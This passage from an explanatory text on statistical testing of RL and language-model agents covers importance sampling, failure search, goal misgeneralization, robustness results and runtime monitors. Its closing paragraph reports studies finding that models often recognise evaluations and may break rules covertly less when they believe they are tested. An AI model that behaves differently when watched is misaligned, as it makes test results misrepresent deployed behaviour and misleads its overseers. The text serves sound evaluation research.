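p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(τ_i) × p(τ_i) / q(τ_i),

where F is 1 if run τ_i fails and 0 otherwise. On average it equals the true failure rate, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

An estimate that is correct on average can still mislead if q almost never produces some of the failures. Suppose the same car also crashes if its acceleration works 40 times in a row, because it then reaches a speed that was rare in the network's training. On the real road, the probability of this is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 133 in a million, roughly 50 times that of the braking failure. In the changed simulation, where acceleration works only 40% of the time, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁶. The engineer would therefore report a crash rate near 2.6 in a million, with a small standard error, when the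 true rate is about 135 in a million.

Drawing some runs from the real distribution is a partial safeguard. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates of language models, uses such a mixture to bound the weights. If 10% of runs come from the real distribution, no run can have a weight above 10. But in the Racetrack example, only 1,000 of 10,000 runs would use real conditions, and the chance of seeing the more common crash at least once would be about 12%.

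Weights can also vary widely when the simulation changes many steps of a run, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 40 steps has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.3, the product can range from about 0.0001 to about 36,000, so a few runs can determine most of the estimate.

### Searching for failures

Another approach, called falsification or adversarial search, is to look for failures directly. Mazouni and colleagues review several methods. Ghosh and colleagues (2018) treat features of the environment as adjustable parameters and search for settings in which the agent breaks a safety rule. They use Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. Other researchers use genetic algorithms. On Racetrack, a test case could be a start state and a list of the steps on which the steering fails. The algorithm would keep the cases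 in which the car came closest to crashing, combine and mutate them, and test the new cases in turn.

A search of this kind can find a crash that random runs would take months to produce, and a single crash proves that the agent isn't perfectly safe. But because the search targets unusual situations, the number of crashes it finds doesn't give the agent's crash rate in ordinary runs. A search might end in a crash in 500 of 1,000 attempts even though the agent crashes only once in a million ordinary runs.

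If the engineer knows how likely each situation is, the crashes found give a lower limit on the agent's crash rate. For example, if a start state occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs and always leads to a crash, the crash rate is at least 1 in 100,000. It could still be much higher, because the search may not have reached every dangerous state. For the same reason, a search that finds no crashes does not give an upper limit like the one from 3 million clean random runs.

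*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an early paper on this problem by Uesato and colleagues, combined search with importance sampling to find failures and estimate their rate. A good agent rarely fails, so it provides few examples of its weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on related but less robust agents. They used the predictions to choose situations for testing the final agent, then reweighted the results to estimate the agent's failure rate. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this was several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation. They concluded that standard evaluation detects rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety.

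This method depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same places as the weaker agents. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, as happened near the start of Barto-big, tests based on the predictions will focus on the wrong places.

Later work tries to measure how much of the set of possible failures a search has covered. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of that set. It instead maps the start states that lead to failure and derives an error guarantee for importance sampling that holds for a finite number of runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that language models' errors are concentrated in certain kinds of test question. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the questions that have produced errors, then reweights the results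 to estimate the overall error rate.

### What the guarantee covers

A DSMC interval applies to one agent, in one model of its environment, with one distribution of start states, and for one property. A change in any of these can invalidate the interval, and its width will not show that this has happened.

Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to errors in the environment model. Suppose accelerations fail 20% of the time in the model but 25% of the time on the real road. A crash that takes two failed accelerations in a row is then about 1.6 times as likely on the road as in the model, and one that takes eight is about six times as likely. Splitting can estimate 0.2⁸ precisely with little computation, but that estimate would be only about a sixth of the real probability.

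If the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most η at each step, the probability of any event within T steps is wrong by at most T × η. With η = 0.0001 and T = 40, a crash probability is off by no more than 0.4 percentage points. With η = 0.05, as in the example of the more slippery road, the limit is above 100%, so it is useless. The engineer then has to test the agent again under the new conditions, as Gros and colleagues did with a 50% failure rate.

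A change in start states is easier to handle if the engineer has tested each state separately. Suppose the estimated crash rates for 300 start cells are all within one percentage point of the true values. The crash rate for any mixture of these cells is a weighted average of their individual rates, so the same weighted average of the estimates is also within one point of the true value.

### An agent that learned a different goal

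Even when the model has no errors, a test can fail to distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin.

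Suppose an agent of this kind collects the coin in all of 10,000 test levels with the coin at the right end. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate is 99.96% to 100%, which is valid for such levels. But an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that always runs to the right would get the same score, so a million more runs on such levels would not distinguish them.

The reward wasn't at fault either, since the agents received it for collecting the coin. To detect the problem, an engineer needs test levels where the coin isn't at the right end, and has to think of this difference before building the test. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

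### Twelve agents under changed conditions

Some changes, such as noisy sensors or motors, are easier to foresee. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing agents under many such changes. It is meant for buyers, such as a telephone company buying software to control its antennas, who can run a vendor's agent but cannot inspect its weights, training or reward.

The experiments used 12 agents, trained with four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a car and a simpler robot, respectively, have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, maximize reward alone. The other two are "Lagrangian" versions of these, which also penalize unsafe behaviour and adjust the penalty during training to keep the average safety cost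 near a limit.

Each agent completed 10,000 runs in every test setting. A run counted as a failure if the agent did not complete the task or its safety cost exceeded 100. An agent passed a setting if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for its failure rate was at most 5%. GS and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction so that all the limits in each group of settings (usually nine) would hold together with 90% confidence.

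Without noise, the observed failure rates were:

| Algorithm | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

Only the TRPO-Lagrangian agents on SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal passed. The one on SafetyCar had an observed rate of 4.6%, below 5%, but failed because its upper limit was 5.1%. It would have passed without the Bonferroni correction, which would have lowered the limit to about 4.9%, or with about 15,000 runs at the same observed rate.

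This close to the threshold, whether an agent passes depends largely on chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 4.6% would pass this test about three times in ten. The SafetyCar agent passed in some settings with noisy actions, where its observed failure rate was 4.4%, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The combined definition of failure matters because task completion and safety violations can each be misleading on their own. The PPO agent on SafetyCar completed the task in every run but exceeded the safety limit in 19.5% of them. On SafetyAnt, the PPO agent exceeded the limit in 97.5% of runs without noise and in none with moderately noisy sensors. But its task failure rate rose from 15.6% to 85.7% with the noise, and a robot that fails early has little time to exceed a speed limit, so the noise had not made it safer.

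### When noise reverses the ranking

On SafetyPointGoal, GS and colleagues added random noise to the agent's observations, its actions, or both. The strongest Gaussian noise they tested produced these failure rates:

| Algorithm | No noise | Noisy actions | Noisy observations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
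| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 3.0% | 67.4% | 68.2% |

The TRPO-Lagrangian agent's failure rate rose from 2.9% to 68.2%, almost entirely because of the noisy observations. Without noise, this agent was the safest of the four and the TRPO agent was the worst, but with both kinds of noise the TRPO agent was the best. A buyer with unreliable sensors who relied on the test without noise would have rejected the agent that handles them best, though none of the four would have been acceptable.

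GS and colleagues use such results to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which an agent is reliable. Their grid is too coarse to show where the TRPO-Lagrangian agent's failure rate crosses 5%. The agent already failed in 38.9% of runs at half the noise level, so the crossing must lie somewhere between no observation noise and that level.

They also tested bounded disturbances, which they call adversarial. These barely affected the same agent, which failed in 2.9% of runs even at the highest level, 0.06. But random uniform noise on the observations, at a level of 0.05, raised its failure rate to 25.2%. A disturbance chosen to do the most harm should be at least as harmful as smaller random noise. Either the two scales measure different things or the attack was weak, so the result is not good evidence that the agent can withstand deliberate interference.

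*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* calculates a true worst case for models small enough to check exactly. In each state, it collects every action the network would take if one of its inputs were off by up to a given amount. A model checker then finds the sequence of errors that makes the failure most likely. In the paper's small example, readings that are off by one can lead a policy with certainty to a state it otherwise never reaches. Ordinary sensor noise would usually do less harm because its errors are not selected to cause the failure.

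Changes to the environment itself could be equally damaging. When GS and colleagues rearranged the SafetyCar environment, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent's failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9% with "mild" changes and to 15.8% with "hard" ones. The PPO agent's rose from 19.5% to 90.9% with mild changes and to 68.3% with hard ones. All four agents did worse with the mild changes than with the hard ones, so the designers' labels were a poor guide to how the agents would perform.

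Other changes did little harm. In the detailed results, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent on SafetyCar had a failure rate of 4.2% when its actions took effect five steps late, slightly lower than without a delay, and it passed. The paper's text nevertheless describes this agent as unreliable when its actions are delayed.

### How far to trust the CORE-RL results

The limits for failure rates are useful, but those for rewards are too loose. On SafetyPointGoal with slightly noisy actions, the PPO agent had a mean reward of 26, and the lower limit for this mean was −274. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, and a margin of 300 points with 10,000 runs implies that they assumed a range of 20,000 for the returns. A range of 100, if they could have justified one, would have given a margin of 1.5 points. The 300-point margin matters less on SafetyAnt, where the TRPO-Lagrangian agent had a mean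 reward of 2,863. The limit applies only to the mean, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

The verdicts also depend on the permitted safety cost. The Lagrangian agents trained with a cost limit of 25, while the tests allowed 100. When GS and colleagues reduced the permitted cost in the tests to 25, the average upper limit for the TRPO-Lagrangian agent on SafetyPointGoal under bounded disturbances rose from 3.3% to 47.5%, so the agent would have failed by a wide margin.

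They suggest saving computation by adding runs only while the preliminary results look promising. With ordinary Clopper–Pearson limits, this would bring back the problem of repeated checking.

GS and colleagues, whose work is a preprint, trained only one agent per algorithm and task, all with the same seed. Their results are therefore weak evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian generally produces safer agents than PPO, though they are strong evidence about these 12 agents in these simulations, because each percentage rests on 10,000 runs. The team also did not test any agent on a physical robot.

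### Watching the agent in use

Because no test can include every situation, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) proposes also monitoring the agent after deployment. The monitor uses the agent's q-values during a run to estimate the probability that the run will end in a safety violation. If the probability is too high, a safety mechanism can take over, for example by applying the brakes. In three standard test problems, the monitor could predict violations about halfway through a run, with few false alarms.

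The monitor learns from test runs labelled safe or unsafe, so it needs examples of failure, and an agent that fails once in a million runs would provide hardly any. If an unfamiliar situation leads the agent to assign high values to dangerous actions, a monitor that relies on those values may not detect the danger. Monitoring can reduce the harm from failures that the tests missed, but the engineer still has to measure how often the monitor itself fails.

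### Agents based on language models

The methods in this section take much longer when each decision requires a large language model. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, timed a simulation of segregation between two groups of residents, who move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. All residents followed a simple rule in one version, while in the other a language model decided for one resident which neighbours were similar. Statistical model checking needed 20 runs for each version, which took 2 seconds with the simple rule and 8,917 seconds with the language model.

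At that speed, a run takes about seven and a half minutes. The 9,701 runs that are always enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point would take 50 days if done one after another, and 3 million clean runs would take 42 years. Blando and colleagues needed only 20 runs because they accepted a fairly wide interval and the results varied little. Their language model was not trained with reinforcement learning for this task, but a trained agent of the same size would be about as slow.

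They had also checked beforehand whether the model could do its job. It answered correctly in all 24 trials, whereas two smaller models made mistakes or got stuck. The trials repeated each of eight prompts three times with the model's randomness set to the minimum, so the answers were not independent. Even if they had been, the 95% upper limit for the model's error rate would be about 12%.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed for language models too. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model produces it. They tested the method on two fairly small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 events, each with an independent estimate for comparison. Some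 of the events had probabilities as low as one in a billion.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also begins with a more failure-prone version of the model, which in one example failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. The method then extrapolates to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. It uses importance sampling on the same runs as a cross-check, but according to the paper, this can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The high-speed crashes in the Racetrack example were failures of this kind.

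A language-model agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A Racetrack driver receives the same 15 numbers about the car and the track in a test as in a real race, but a language model reads text, and the wording of a task or an implausible detail can reveal that the situation is artificial. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that believing they are in a test can make models less likely to break rules covertly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests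 from real use. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test runs are not a sample of its behaviour in deployment, and running more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong value.
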